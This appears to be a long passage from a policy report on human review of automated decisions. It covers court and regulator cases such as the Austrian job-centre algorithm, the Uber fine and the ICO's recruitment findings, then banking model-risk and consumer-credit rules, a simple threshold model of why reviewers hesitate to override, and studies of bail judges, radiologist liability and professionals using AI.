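### The Austrian job-centre algorithm

The Austrian courts had to consider how much weight to give an instruction that reviewers think for themselves. Austria's public employment service had developed a system that estimated each jobseeker's chances of finding work and sorted people into three groups. The group affected what support a person could expect, and an adviser could change a person's group.

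In August 2020 the Austrian data-protection authority prohibited the system, partly because it feared that advisers would routinely adopt its scores. The employment service answered that its advisers had the final say and that it had told them not to adopt the scores uncritically. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the employment service in December 2020 and lifted the ban.

The Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside in December 2023, two weeks after the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling on credit scores. The Austrian case went back to the lower court, which had to examine how far the score determined what advisers did.

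The instructions still matter under this approach, but as evidence of how advisers behave. They help an employer most when the rest of the job is consistent with them. An adviser who has read that scores are fallible, has time to interview the jobseeker and can change the group in a minute will probably correct a wrong group. The same instruction is much weaker evidence if the adviser has ten minutes per person and must justify every change to a supervisor, but can accept the score without explanation.

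Such an instruction also gives reviewers some protection. If a manager criticises a loan officer for departing from a score, the officer can point to a written policy that told staff to question scores. This protection is weaker than a ban on retaliation, since the manager can still mark the officer down for something else.

### The €825 million fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty in this field, for automated decisions that had no human reviewer. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, summarises the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

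Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they detected possible fraud or when customer reviews were too low. If reviews stayed low, the systems closed the account permanently. Drivers lost their income from Uber while locked out. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that these decisions were fully automated and broke the GDPR's prohibition on such decisions, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

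The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human-rights organisation. It passed to the Dutch regulator because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board says the incidents occurred between 2018 and 2022, but the news report *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) gives the dates as 2020 to 2022.

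Uber told Reuters that it strongly disagreed with the decision and considered the fine disproportionate. It said its current policies included human review and let drivers contest suspensions, and that it no longer permanently closed accounts through automated systems alone. The last assurance covers only permanent closures, but the European Data Protection Board reports that Uber has stopped all the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has issued a final ruling.

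According to Gore-Langton, the Uber fine is the second-largest ever issued under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that the Irish regulator imposed on Meta in 2023. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens punished Uber for lacking human review, and the published summary does not mention staff who were afraid to override the system. The fine is therefore little evidence of how a regulator would treat a company that employs reviewers and then penalises them for disagreeing with the system.

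An €825 million fine for having no human in the process makes token review more tempting, because a company that reads about it may quickly add a reviewer. If that reviewer has twenty seconds per case and no power to restore an account, the company has repeated the weakness that the Amsterdam court found in Uber's defence.

### Rejected candidates in the ICO's recruitment findings

In March 2026, the ICO reported that token review was common among employers using automated recruitment tools, which score candidates on written applications or skills tests. The evidence indicated that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Most employers believed that the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected people by hand.

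Managers focused on candidates with high scores, and the ICO frequently saw evidence that they were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. In its case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager is trained to review all the scores. The manager starts with the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button.

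One vacancy can thus produce both human and automated decisions. The decision to hire was human because a manager weighed the successful candidate's answers against their score, but a rejected candidate may have been turned down automatically, without the safeguards that Article 22C requires.

An average across all candidates would hide this problem. Suppose 20 green candidates receive ten minutes each and 180 red ones receive five seconds each. The average is just over a minute per candidate, which may look tolerable for a first sift, but nobody has considered 90% of the applicants. These figures are invented, but the pattern is the same as in the case study. An auditor should therefore look at the rejected candidates separately.

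The ICO attributes the risk to the volume of applications. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers with many candidates from relying too heavily on scores. The ICO does not suggest that managers feared punishment, and having 200 applications to read in an afternoon would be reason enough for a manager to trust the scores.

The ICO told employers to make human involvement meaningful for every candidate or apply those safeguards. It also expects developers to review how they design and market their tools. One obvious design to review is a dashboard that lists candidates marked green first and requires an extra click to see the answers of those marked red.

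### What courts and regulators have asked to see

In all of these disputes except the one that led to Uber's fine, the organisation had a person somewhere in its process or planned to have one, and the questions were about what that person contributed. The Amsterdam court wanted to know who Uber's reviewers were and what qualified them. The Austrian Supreme Administrative Court wanted findings on how far advisers' decisions depended on the score. The ICO looked at what managers did with the candidates they rejected, and asked employers how they prevented overreliance.

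An organisation can answer few of these questions with a written policy. It needs records of reviewers' training and powers, and evidence of what they considered in individual cases, including those where they agreed with the system. It has to collect these as it goes along, because reviewers' reasoning is hard to recover later. Uber could hardly have reconstructed years afterwards what an employee in Kraków had thought about a particular driver.

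None of these courts or regulators ruled on penalties for reviewers who override automated decisions, partly because of who can bring a complaint. Drivers, jobseekers and rejected candidates can complain about the decisions they receive, but they cannot see reviewers' appraisals or find out why a reviewer lost a bonus. Reviewers know these things but usually have no claim under Article 22, because the decision was about someone else.

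A regulator investigating token review could ask about reviewers' bonuses and appraisals without any new law, because the answers are directly relevant to whether the reviewers have real authority.

The Platform Work Directive offers another route, because it gives overseers an interest of their own to defend in court. The first ruling on a penalty for overriding an automated decision may well come from an employment dispute in Estonia, Italy, Lithuania or Slovakia, brought by someone disciplined for unblocking a driver's account.

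## What financial regulators ask about overrides and challenge

Bank supervisors wrote about what makes staff willing to challenge a computer model years before data-protection regulators did. They worried mainly that an uncorrected error in a bank's credit model could lead to thousands of bad loans and put depositors' money at risk. They were less concerned with the applicant whom our loan officer wrongly refuses, although a bank that catches its model's errors should also refuse fewer people by mistake.

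Supervisors call this work model risk management. They use "model" to mean a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as credit scores. Model risk is the harm that can follow when a bank relies on a model that is wrong or misuses a sound one. For example, a credit score built from the records of salaried customers may contain an error, or it may work well until a branch starts using it on self-employed builders, whose income is irregular.

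### Effective challenge in the 2011 US guidance

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, was the main American text for fifteen years. It came from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", which the agencies defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limitations and get it changed.

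The agencies said that effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. Competence meant enough technical knowledge to criticise a model. Influence came from explicit authority, standing within the bank and backing from senior management. These two resemble the "authority and competence" that the Article 29 Working Party later asked of reviewers. The agencies also included incentives, eight years before the ICO advised that reviewers should be confident they would not be penalised. They expected stronger challenge from people who worked separately from the model's developers, in a bank whose pay and culture supported them.

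The agencies were fairly specific about pay. They said a bank could tie pay and appraisals to the quality of validation (testing whether a model works as intended) and to "the degree of critical, unbiased review". Under that approach, a validator who found a serious fault the week before launch would be judged to have done well, even if the sales department objected. The agencies also wanted a culture that encourages staff to question decisions. Marking validators down for finding faults would have gone against both points, but the agencies never wrote that staff must not be penalised.

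These passages concern validators, who test the model. Our loan officer, who applies the score to one person at a time, is a "model user", and the agencies trusted users' challenges less than validators'. Users tend to focus on whatever affects their own results or pay, and are less likely to question an output that benefits them. An officer who earns a bonus on each loan granted will notice many mistaken refusals but few mistaken approvals. The agencies therefore told banks to seek criticism from outside the business line as well. Evidence that a bank's validators are independent and well rewarded does not show whether its loan officers feel free to override the score.

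The agencies treated overrides first as a sign of faults in the model. They wrote that users of virtually any model will sometimes ignore or reverse its output, and that when they do, the model is in some respect falling short or has limitations. Banks should examine the reasons and track how the overridden cases turn out. If overrides are frequent, or consistently improve on the model's results, the model often needs revising. After a run of overrides at our officer's branch, the bank should therefore check how the score treats arrears during illness before asking whether the officer is at fault.

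### The 2026 replacement

The US agencies withdrew this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued its replacement, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text keeps effective challenge but now bases it on expertise, independence, and "organizational standing and influence". It mentions incentives only in an example of a conflict of interest, where a model's developers and validators have different incentives. It omits the earlier passages on pay, culture and the analysis of overrides.

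These omissions don't necessarily mean that the agencies think pay has stopped mattering, since they shortened the guidance throughout and gave no sign of such a change. They still want challengers to be independent enough to stay objective, and an employee who expects to lose a bonus over a critical finding has little independence. But the guidance no longer contains the passages that a risk manager at an American bank could most usefully quote to protect staff who override.

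The new guidance also has less force. It sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face "supervisory criticism" for ignoring it. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

It also covers fewer systems. The agencies now exclude rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so a statistical credit score is still a model, but a simple rule that refuses anyone with two missed payments probably is not. They also exclude generative AI and agentic AI (which carries out tasks with some independence). If a bank has a language model read an applicant's file and recommend a refusal, the principles on effective challenge do not apply to that recommendation, though the agencies expect the bank to find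 suitable controls of its own. The agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use such systems, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

### The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles

UK guidance still addresses incentives. *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), also known as SS1/23, sets out the expectations of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety and soundness. It has been in force since May 2024 and covers banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. Other firms may follow it if they find it useful.

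The PRA wrote that validators should have the "organisational standing and incentives" to report a model's limitations and escalate its misuse promptly. It suggested that a bank could keep them impartial by giving them reporting lines and incentive structures separate from the developers'. Internal auditors should independently verify that validators have this standing and these incentives.

That last step goes beyond the ICO's audit toolkit, which has no item on penalties. To check a validator's incentives, an auditor has to ask how the bank pays and appraises the validator. SS1/23 does not extend this check to loan officers, but a bank could do so with little extra work, since its auditors would already be asking human resources for the same kind of records.

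The PRA also expects model users to be accountable for considering a model's known limitations when they use its output, which may help our officer more directly. If the bank has documented that the score handles temporary illness badly, an officer who confirms a refusal without taking the illness into account has arguably neglected part of the job. The bank should expect a conscientious user to override the score in such a case, and a manager would find it awkward to criticise the officer for doing so.

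The PRA also lists "model overrides" among post-model adjustments, which are changes to a model's output to allow for risks the model misses. Banks must justify and document these adjustments and subject them to independent review. They must also explain how they calculate an adjustment and when they will reduce or remove it. These requirements seem designed for larger corrections, such as adding 10% to the expected losses on every commercial property loan, so they are an awkward fit for one officer's change to one application. The PRA lets the depth of review vary with the size of the adjustment, so an override on a single personal loan should need very little review. A cautious compliance team might still delay every override by sending it to a committee.

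The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) shows that the April 2026 amendment to SS1/23 changed only one paragraph, on the approval of capital models. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes SS1/23 as a live supervisory expectation "with enforcement bite", whereas the American agencies have said that their own guidance does not have that force.

### Overrides and the names attached to them

Capital rules deal with overrides more closely than any of this guidance. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, and riskier loans require more of it. Some banks are allowed to use their own models to sort borrowers into risk grades, and the grades affect how much capital the bank needs. A bank could lower its capital requirement and save money by manually moving borrowers to safer grades, so supervisors want to know who changed what.

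Article 172(3) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013), the Capital Requirements Regulation, requires banks that use their own credit grades to document when human judgement may override the inputs or outputs of the grading process, and which staff may approve this. Banks must record each override and the person responsible, then analyse how the overridden loans performed, including for each person responsible. The UK kept the rule after leaving the EU, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's rulebook is due to replace this part of the regulation on 1 January 2027.

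These rules allow staff to override a grade. Article 174 requires banks to complement statistical models with human judgement, taking account of relevant information that the model leaves out, such as the applicant's three months of illness. The European Banking Authority, which writes detailed guidelines under the regulation, also asks banks to set a maximum acceptable rate of overrides for each model and to act if staff exceed it. Where overrides are numerous, the bank should improve the model. That remedy is sensible but takes months. A branch manager who learns that the limit is close can lower the rate much faster by telling officers to stop overriding grades.

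Article 172(3) concerns grades, so it may not apply if our officer approves a loan against the score without changing the borrower's grade. A bank that uses one score for both lending and capital still has good reason to keep a single log.

Such a log helps overseers see that overrides happen and that the bank lets them stand. They can also use it to identify an officer who moves friends into better grades, or to clear an honest one. If borrowers whom our officer approved against the score repay as reliably as everyone else, the bank has evidence that the score is too harsh. An anonymous log could provide this evidence for the bank as a whole, but it wouldn't show whose judgement was good or who needed training.

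The same log also makes it easy to blame officers for bad luck. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 equally good officers each approve 20 loans against the score, and each loan has a 5% chance of default. Each officer should expect one default, but by chance alone about three of the 40 will have three or more. Those three will look reckless in a table of results by officer. Few officers make enough overrides in a year for such a table to separate judgement from luck.

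Article 172(3) requires banks to analyse overridden loans by person, so an officer who never overrides a grade does not appear in the table. It does not require the same analysis for refusals that an officer should have changed. Those applicants never borrowed from the bank, so it has no repayments to examine. An officer who understands this can stay out of trouble by agreeing with the score, and the bank will have no figure for the harm that results.

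Article 172(3) requires a bank to analyse overrides but does not restrict how it uses the results. A risk team can use them to correct the score, and a branch manager can use them in a staff appraisal.

### The right to a human in EU consumer credit

Unlike capital rules, which protect the bank, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, protects the borrower. Member states had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. Article 18 gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. They can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the lending decision.

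Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 18 still applies when an officer really made the decision, because it covers any assessment that "involves" a score. An applicant whom our loan officer refuses can therefore ask for a review whether or not the officer really decided, and the lender can't avoid this by having the officer merely sign the first decision.

A second officer who reviews the refusal may have to contradict both the score and a colleague. Article 18 does not specify what authority this officer must have or how the lender must treat them afterwards.

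The directive bars lenders from tying the pay of staff who assess creditworthiness to the number or proportion of applications accepted. This rule guards against reckless lending and removes one bad reason for overriding a refusal. It does not address an officer who loses a bonus because one loan approved despite a poor score went bad, or who earns more by closing files quickly.

### Guidance on AI from financial supervisors

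The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, has chosen to apply its existing rules to AI. According to Addleshaw Goddard, these include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the regime that makes named senior managers accountable for their areas. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October and updated on 1 December, collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervisory work and from firms testing AI with its help. These examples can influence what supervisors expect, but firms' duties still come from the rules. A lender whose officers are afraid to correct a faulty score could have trouble with the Consumer Duty because customers bear the result, though this is an inference from a general duty and the lender would probably dispute it.

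In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. The guidelines include human oversight among the controls for AI systems and call for stricter controls where the risk is greater. Under the authority's voluntary 2018 principles, firms should give people a way to appeal against AI-driven decisions that affect them, and should take account of relevant new information those people supply.

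The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, issued an opinion on AI governance to national supervisors in August 2025. It explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk. The opinion would usually cover a system that sorts motor claims, but not one that prices life or health insurance for individuals, which the Act treats as high-risk. EIOPA expects human oversight in proportion to the risk and the insurer's size.

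Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. This has obvious appeal for a bank that makes a million small decisions a day, and it puts responsibility on people who can replace a bad model, which a loan officer cannot do. But a senior manager who answers for the whole system needs to hear about its mistakes, and the officer who reads the files is well placed to notice them.

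### Authority, incentives and penalties compared

The banking and consumer credit texts differ in how much they offer someone who disagrees with a model.

| | Authority | Incentives | Ban on penalising a reviewer for an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2011 (withdrawn) | Explicit authority for validators | Pay, appraisal and culture should support validators | No |
| US guidance, 2026 | Standing and influence for those who challenge models | Only as an example of a conflict of interest | No |
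| SS1/23 | Organisational standing for validators | Validators need suitable incentives, and auditors check them | No |
| Capital Requirements Regulation, Article 172(3) | Banks must document who may approve overrides | No | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Consumers can request a review, but the reviewer's powers are unspecified | Assessors' pay must not depend on applications accepted | No |

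A bank can therefore comply with every text in the table and still cut a loan officer's bonus for overriding automated decisions. A data protection officer who wants to cite a regulator against this has to rely on the ICO or the Dutch and European data-protection authorities, whose guidance the bank's risk department may never have read. SS1/23 is probably a better starting point with that department, because it already accepts that validators need the right incentives and only has to be persuaded that people who challenge individual outputs need them too.

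### Fair lending and the case for fewer overrides

American lenders have a strong reason to limit overrides. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids them to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex, and overrides can introduce discrimination into an otherwise uniform process. In a low-side override, an officer approves someone whose score is below the cut-off; in a high-side override, an officer refuses someone whose score is above it. If officers make exceptions for white applicants more readily than for Black applicants with the same score, the bank has treated people differently because of race, even if the score itself is fair.

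The federal banking agencies' fair-lending examination procedures, issued in 2009, list warning signs that include a relatively high percentage of overrides, a lack of clear guidance on when staff may make them, and poor records of the reasons. Each sign is only a reason for examiners to look further, typically by comparing the files of similar applicants from different groups.

In 1999 the US Justice Department sued Deposit Guaranty National Bank in Mississippi. The lawsuit, which the bank settled, alleged that letting staff override credit scores had led the bank to refuse Black applicants more often than comparable white applicants.

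Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants score just below a lender's cut-off, and officers approve 20 of the white applicants and eight of the Black ones. There may be a good reason on file for each of the 28 approvals. The lender still has to explain the gap, even though it may result from decisions by a dozen officers who never discussed their cases. If the lender had allowed no overrides, it would have refused all 200 applicants and had no gap to explain. This gives its lawyers, and any manager who would face the examination, a reason to favor banning overrides.

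Regulatory pressure has eased somewhat. In July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, in which a neutral policy falls harder on one group. In April 2026 it also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, though its list of withdrawals did not include the 2009 procedures. But overrides are still a risk for the lender, because an officer who favours white applicants case by case is engaging in disparate treatment, which remains unlawful.

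A high override rate suggested a faulty score to a model specialist following the 2011 guidance on model risk, and biased staff to an examiner following the fair-lending procedures. Either explanation could be right, and a bank needs the reasons for individual overrides to find out which. A bank that discourages all overrides loses that information and the corrections that overrides make.

A better response is to remove two of the examiners' warning signs, which a bank can do without reducing overrides. It can write down when officers may depart from the score and require them to record why. If the criteria include arrears that arose during an illness and have since been cleared, our officer can cite that criterion, and so can a colleague at another branch with a different applicant. The officer is then applying the bank's policy rather than making a personal exception, so the override is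 easier to defend to an examiner and harder for a manager to punish.

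## Why a reviewer who disagrees may still approve

Protecting reviewers from penalties helps only if penalties keep them from overturning decisions. Our loan officer can confirm a wrong refusal for reasons other than fear, and a promise of no reprisals would not change that decision.

The officer may not notice the error, having seen the missed payments but not reached the letter about the illness. Or the officer may read the letter but defer to the machine, assuming that a score based on thousands of borrowers somehow accounts for illness. Or the officer may be fairly sure the refusal is wrong but confirm it anyway, because an officer who overrides it could lose a bonus. The first two cases are automation bias. Only the third is an unrecorded disagreement, because the officer still thinks the output is wrong when approving it.

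Freedom from penalty helps only reviewers who approve out of fear. An officer who misses the letter needs more time or a better screen, and one who defers to the score needs to know how often it is wrong and what it leaves out.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) similarly distinguishes overseers who fail to detect an inaccurate output from those who fail to intervene effectively. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) cites Sterz and colleagues, who argue that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions, and the motivation to do the job properly. A frightened officer may have the software permission to intervene, understand the file and be alert, but lacks the motivation because the bank has given them a reason not to do the job properly.

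### A threshold for overriding

A small model makes the effect of fear easier to see. Suppose the reviewer thinks the output is wrong with probability q. The reviewer's loss is A from overriding a correct output and B from following a wrong one. Any override also adds a loss of c for the effort it takes, such as the time to write it up. The model counts only losses to the reviewer, not those to the bank or the applicant.

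A reviewer who overrides is mistaken with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is (1 − q)A + c. A reviewer who follows the output faces an expected cost of qB. Overriding is cheaper when qB is greater than (1 − q)A + c, which rearranges to:

q > (A + c) / (A + B)

The right-hand side is the reviewer's threshold, meaning how sure they must be before an override pays. The numbers below are invented.

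| Situation | A | B | c | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes cost the same, and overriding takes no effort | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| A wrong override costs three times as much | 30 | 10 | 0 | 75% |
| The same, and overriding takes some effort | 30 | 10 | 2 | 80% |
| No extra penalty, but nobody notices wrongly confirmed outputs | 10 | 1 | 2 | Above 100% |

An officer who needs to be 80% sure that a refusal is wrong before overturning it will confirm the refusal when only 78% sure. The officer is careful and understands the score, and more training would change the decision only if it made the officer surer that the refusal was wrong.

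A rule that costs officers money for any override, right or wrong, counts toward c, not A. It does more damage there because once c is larger than B, the threshold passes 100% and the officer will confirm a refusal even when certain it is wrong.

The last row applies to wrong refusals, which are rarely discovered because the bank has no repayments from refused applicants to examine. B is then close to zero, so even the small effort of an override is enough to deter the reviewer. Removing penalties will not change this unless someone also checks for wrong refusals.

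A bank should not want A to be zero either. If A is zero, B is 10 and c is 2, the threshold is 20%, and the officer would overturn refusals that were probably right.

The model leaves out the harm to the applicant, who may lose far more from a wrong refusal than the reviewer does. It also leaves out conscience, which in practice adds to B. If confirming a doubtful refusal troubles the officer enough to raise B from 10 to 20, the threshold falls from 80% to 64%. This is probably why some reviewers override even in workplaces that punish it. An organisation that relies on this leaves its most scrupulous staff to take the penalties while others stay silent.

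The model also treats q as fixed, although it depends on how carefully the reviewer reads the file. A reviewer who misses the letter about the illness has a low q, and one who defers to the score lowers their own q. Fear of a penalty may eventually lower q as well, since an officer who knows that they rarely benefit from overriding has little reason to read the file. Officers may therefore be out of the habit of reading files carefully by the time a bank lifts a long-standing penalty.

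### When the recommendation becomes the default

A wrong override may feel like a loss to the reviewer even if the employer does not set out to punish it. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision-maker who treats the machine's recommendation as a reference point and suffers an extra loss if departing from it turns out badly.

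In their model, an organisation designs an algorithm that recommends either a safe or a risky action. A person with information the algorithm lacks then chooses between them. For a lender, refusing is safe and lending is risky. The organisation and the person agree on how bad each kind of mistake is, except that the person bears an additional cost, Δ, for a mistake made against the recommendation. In the threshold model, A is the ordinary cost of the mistake plus Δ, so when A rises from 10 to 30 in the table, Δ is 20. Only the loan officer bears that 20, because a bad loan costs the bank the same whatever the algorithm recommended.

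McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as Δ grows, people follow recommendations at least as often as before, and the organisation's expected losses stay the same or rise. The losses come from people not using what they know. The officer, for example, knows about the illness, which is missing from the algorithm's data, but that knowledge does not affect the decision. When Δ is very large and the person has much more information than the algorithm, the organisation can do better by giving no recommendation at all.

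Part of Δ comes from institutions. McLaughlin and Spiess mention audits, malpractice suits, and the hiring manager who must explain a poor recruit hired against the recommendation of a pre-employment test. The penalties are also unequal. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer, but one who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may be sued.

The rest of Δ may come from ordinary psychology. People tend to feel a loss more sharply than a gain of the same size, and if they measure losses from what the recommendation would have given them, this alone produces a Δ in the model. Suppose losses weigh twice as much as gains. A loss of 10 from a wrong override then feels like 20, and with B at 10 and no effort, the threshold is 67%. Reviewers might therefore remain somewhat reluctant to override even if every penalty were abolished.

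One remedy is for the algorithm to give no recommendation when its confidence is low. A lender could show a borderline applicant's file without the word "refuse", so that the officer has no default to depart from. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that with a neutral option that carries no extra loss, a designer can do at least as well as the person or the machine alone. They assume that people interpret the recommendations correctly, which is optimistic. Their finding that deference is wasteful also assumes that the person and the organisation already agree about mistakes. If an officer tends to approve loans to friends, pressure to follow the score could improve the decisions.

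### Bail judges in Kentucky

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies judges in Kentucky who began to receive a recommendation while the prediction behind it stayed the same. Within 24 hours of an arrested person's arrival in jail, a court officer phoned a judge, who decided in a few minutes whether the person had to post money to get out. The officer could mention a risk level of low, moderate or high, which came from a points checklist predicting whether the defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, but it did not change the checklist.

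Judges changed their decisions in response to the recommendations even though they already knew the risk levels, so the recommendations mattered for more than the information they carried. Albright compared about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a baseline of 31%, relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

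That figure somewhat overstates the effect, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that they were already using it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% among defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for defendants with only misdemeanour charges and no risk factors, whom judges could already recognise as low-risk without a checklist.

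Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to the state's advice if a released defendant committed a crime. In the threshold model, this lowers B, the reviewer's loss from a mistake made by following the recommendation. If B falls from 10 to 5 while A stays at 10 and overriding takes no effort, the threshold for overriding rises from 50% to 67%. An employer can therefore discourage overrides without threatening anyone, by never questioning decisions that match the score.

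The court data do not measure blame or fear, so this explanation is inferred from the pattern of decisions. Judges may instead have complied because the legislature had told them what it wanted. No statute supports a bank's score, though the head of lending may want reviewers to follow it.

Even after the increase, the judges still required money in roughly half of the cases where the state advised against it. Overriding the recommendation took little effort, since a judge only had to give the officer on the phone a reason such as "flight risk". It was also safe, because nobody can show that a defendant who stayed in jail would have behaved well outside. With A and c both low, the model predicts frequent overrides, but these may not improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than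 the algorithm when they overrode it.

### What jurors make of a radiologist who disagrees with AI

Kentucky's judges could expect protection from blame if they followed a recommendation. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and colleagues measured how much people blame a radiologist for departing from one. They asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in each version of a case, but the role of AI varied. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* and 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

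| What jurors heard | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often it misses things | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the abnormality, and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Compared with using no AI, a radiologist's disagreement with a correct AI raised the share siding with the patient by about 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 14 for the cancer. This comes close to measuring Δ directly, because the patient's injury was the same and only the disregarded recommendation was new. Agreeing with a mistaken AI did not significantly protect the radiologist, unlike the protection Albright infers for Kentucky's judges.

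A radiologist who knew these figures would have a reason to go along with any abnormality the AI flagged, including one that looked like a smudge. The patient might then get a needless scan, but the doctor would be unlikely to be sued over it.

Jurors sided with the patient less often when they were told about the AI's error rates. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the brain bleed, telling jurors how many of the AI's "normal" results are wrong cut support for the patient from half to about a third, as Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) also reports. In the cancer case, where the AI had found the tumour, telling them how often its alarms are false cut support from 78.7% to 73.1%. A manager judging a failed override might likewise be fairer after seeing how often the score is wrong.

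The participants read short summaries, so they had less information than a real jury. Their judgments show how outsiders assign blame, not how radiologists behave when they expect to be blamed. And a bank's loan officer answers to a branch manager more often than to a jury. The experiment suggests that the fear of blame is reasonable, but it does not show how many wrong outputs people approve because of it.

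### Professionals who could override for free

The Joint Research Centre experiment that the EDPS cited tests what professionals do when nobody punishes them. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. Job applicants added numbers for five minutes. Loan applicants received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

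The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" version ignored both. Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants picked that person only about 55% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

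The AI still influenced the results. Without it, participants somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became discrimination against women with the generic one, even though the researchers had warned participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. Participants' own preferences still affected the results in all three groups.

No participant risked a bonus or had to explain an override to a manager, so the experiment cannot show how much a penalty would have changed their decisions. It is still evidence against the idea that professionals always defer to a machine. If a bank's officers almost never override a score, a natural inclination to obey computers doesn't fully explain it. An auditor should also consider whether the score is very good, whether the officers are rushed, and whether they are penalized for overriding it.

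The finding about company interests, which the EDPS also cited, comes from interviews with 13 volunteers, not from the 1,411 participants' choices. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. The researchers deliberately give no counts for the interview themes in the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), so readers can't tell how many of the 13 held this view.

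Reviewers may approve decisions they disagree with out of loyalty to their employer, even if nobody threatens them. A loan officer who believes the bank cares far more about avoiding bad loans than about losing customers will confirm doubtful refusals out of a sense of duty. A ban on penalties would not change that officer's decisions, but a clear statement that the bank wants wrong refusals corrected might. The participants asked for more guidance on when to override the AI. One bank employee described AI suggestions as recommendations that staff could depart from with a good justification, such as having spoken to the customer.

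Reviewers' own accounts of whether they defer to a system are unreliable. Gaudeul and colleagues found no significant relation between whether participants said they had relied on the AI and how often they had followed it. Someone auditing a bank may learn more by asking what happened to the last officer who overrode the system's score.

### Answerable for the outcome or for the process

Many managers would reply that some fear is useful, because an officer who has to answer for a bad loan will read the file properly. The threshold model partly supports them. With A and B both at 10 and c at 2, the threshold is 60%. If the bank makes officers more accountable for both kinds of mistake, so that A and B rise to 30, the threshold falls to 53%. When more is at stake, the effort of an override matters less, and the officer is more likely to look for the letter about the illness.

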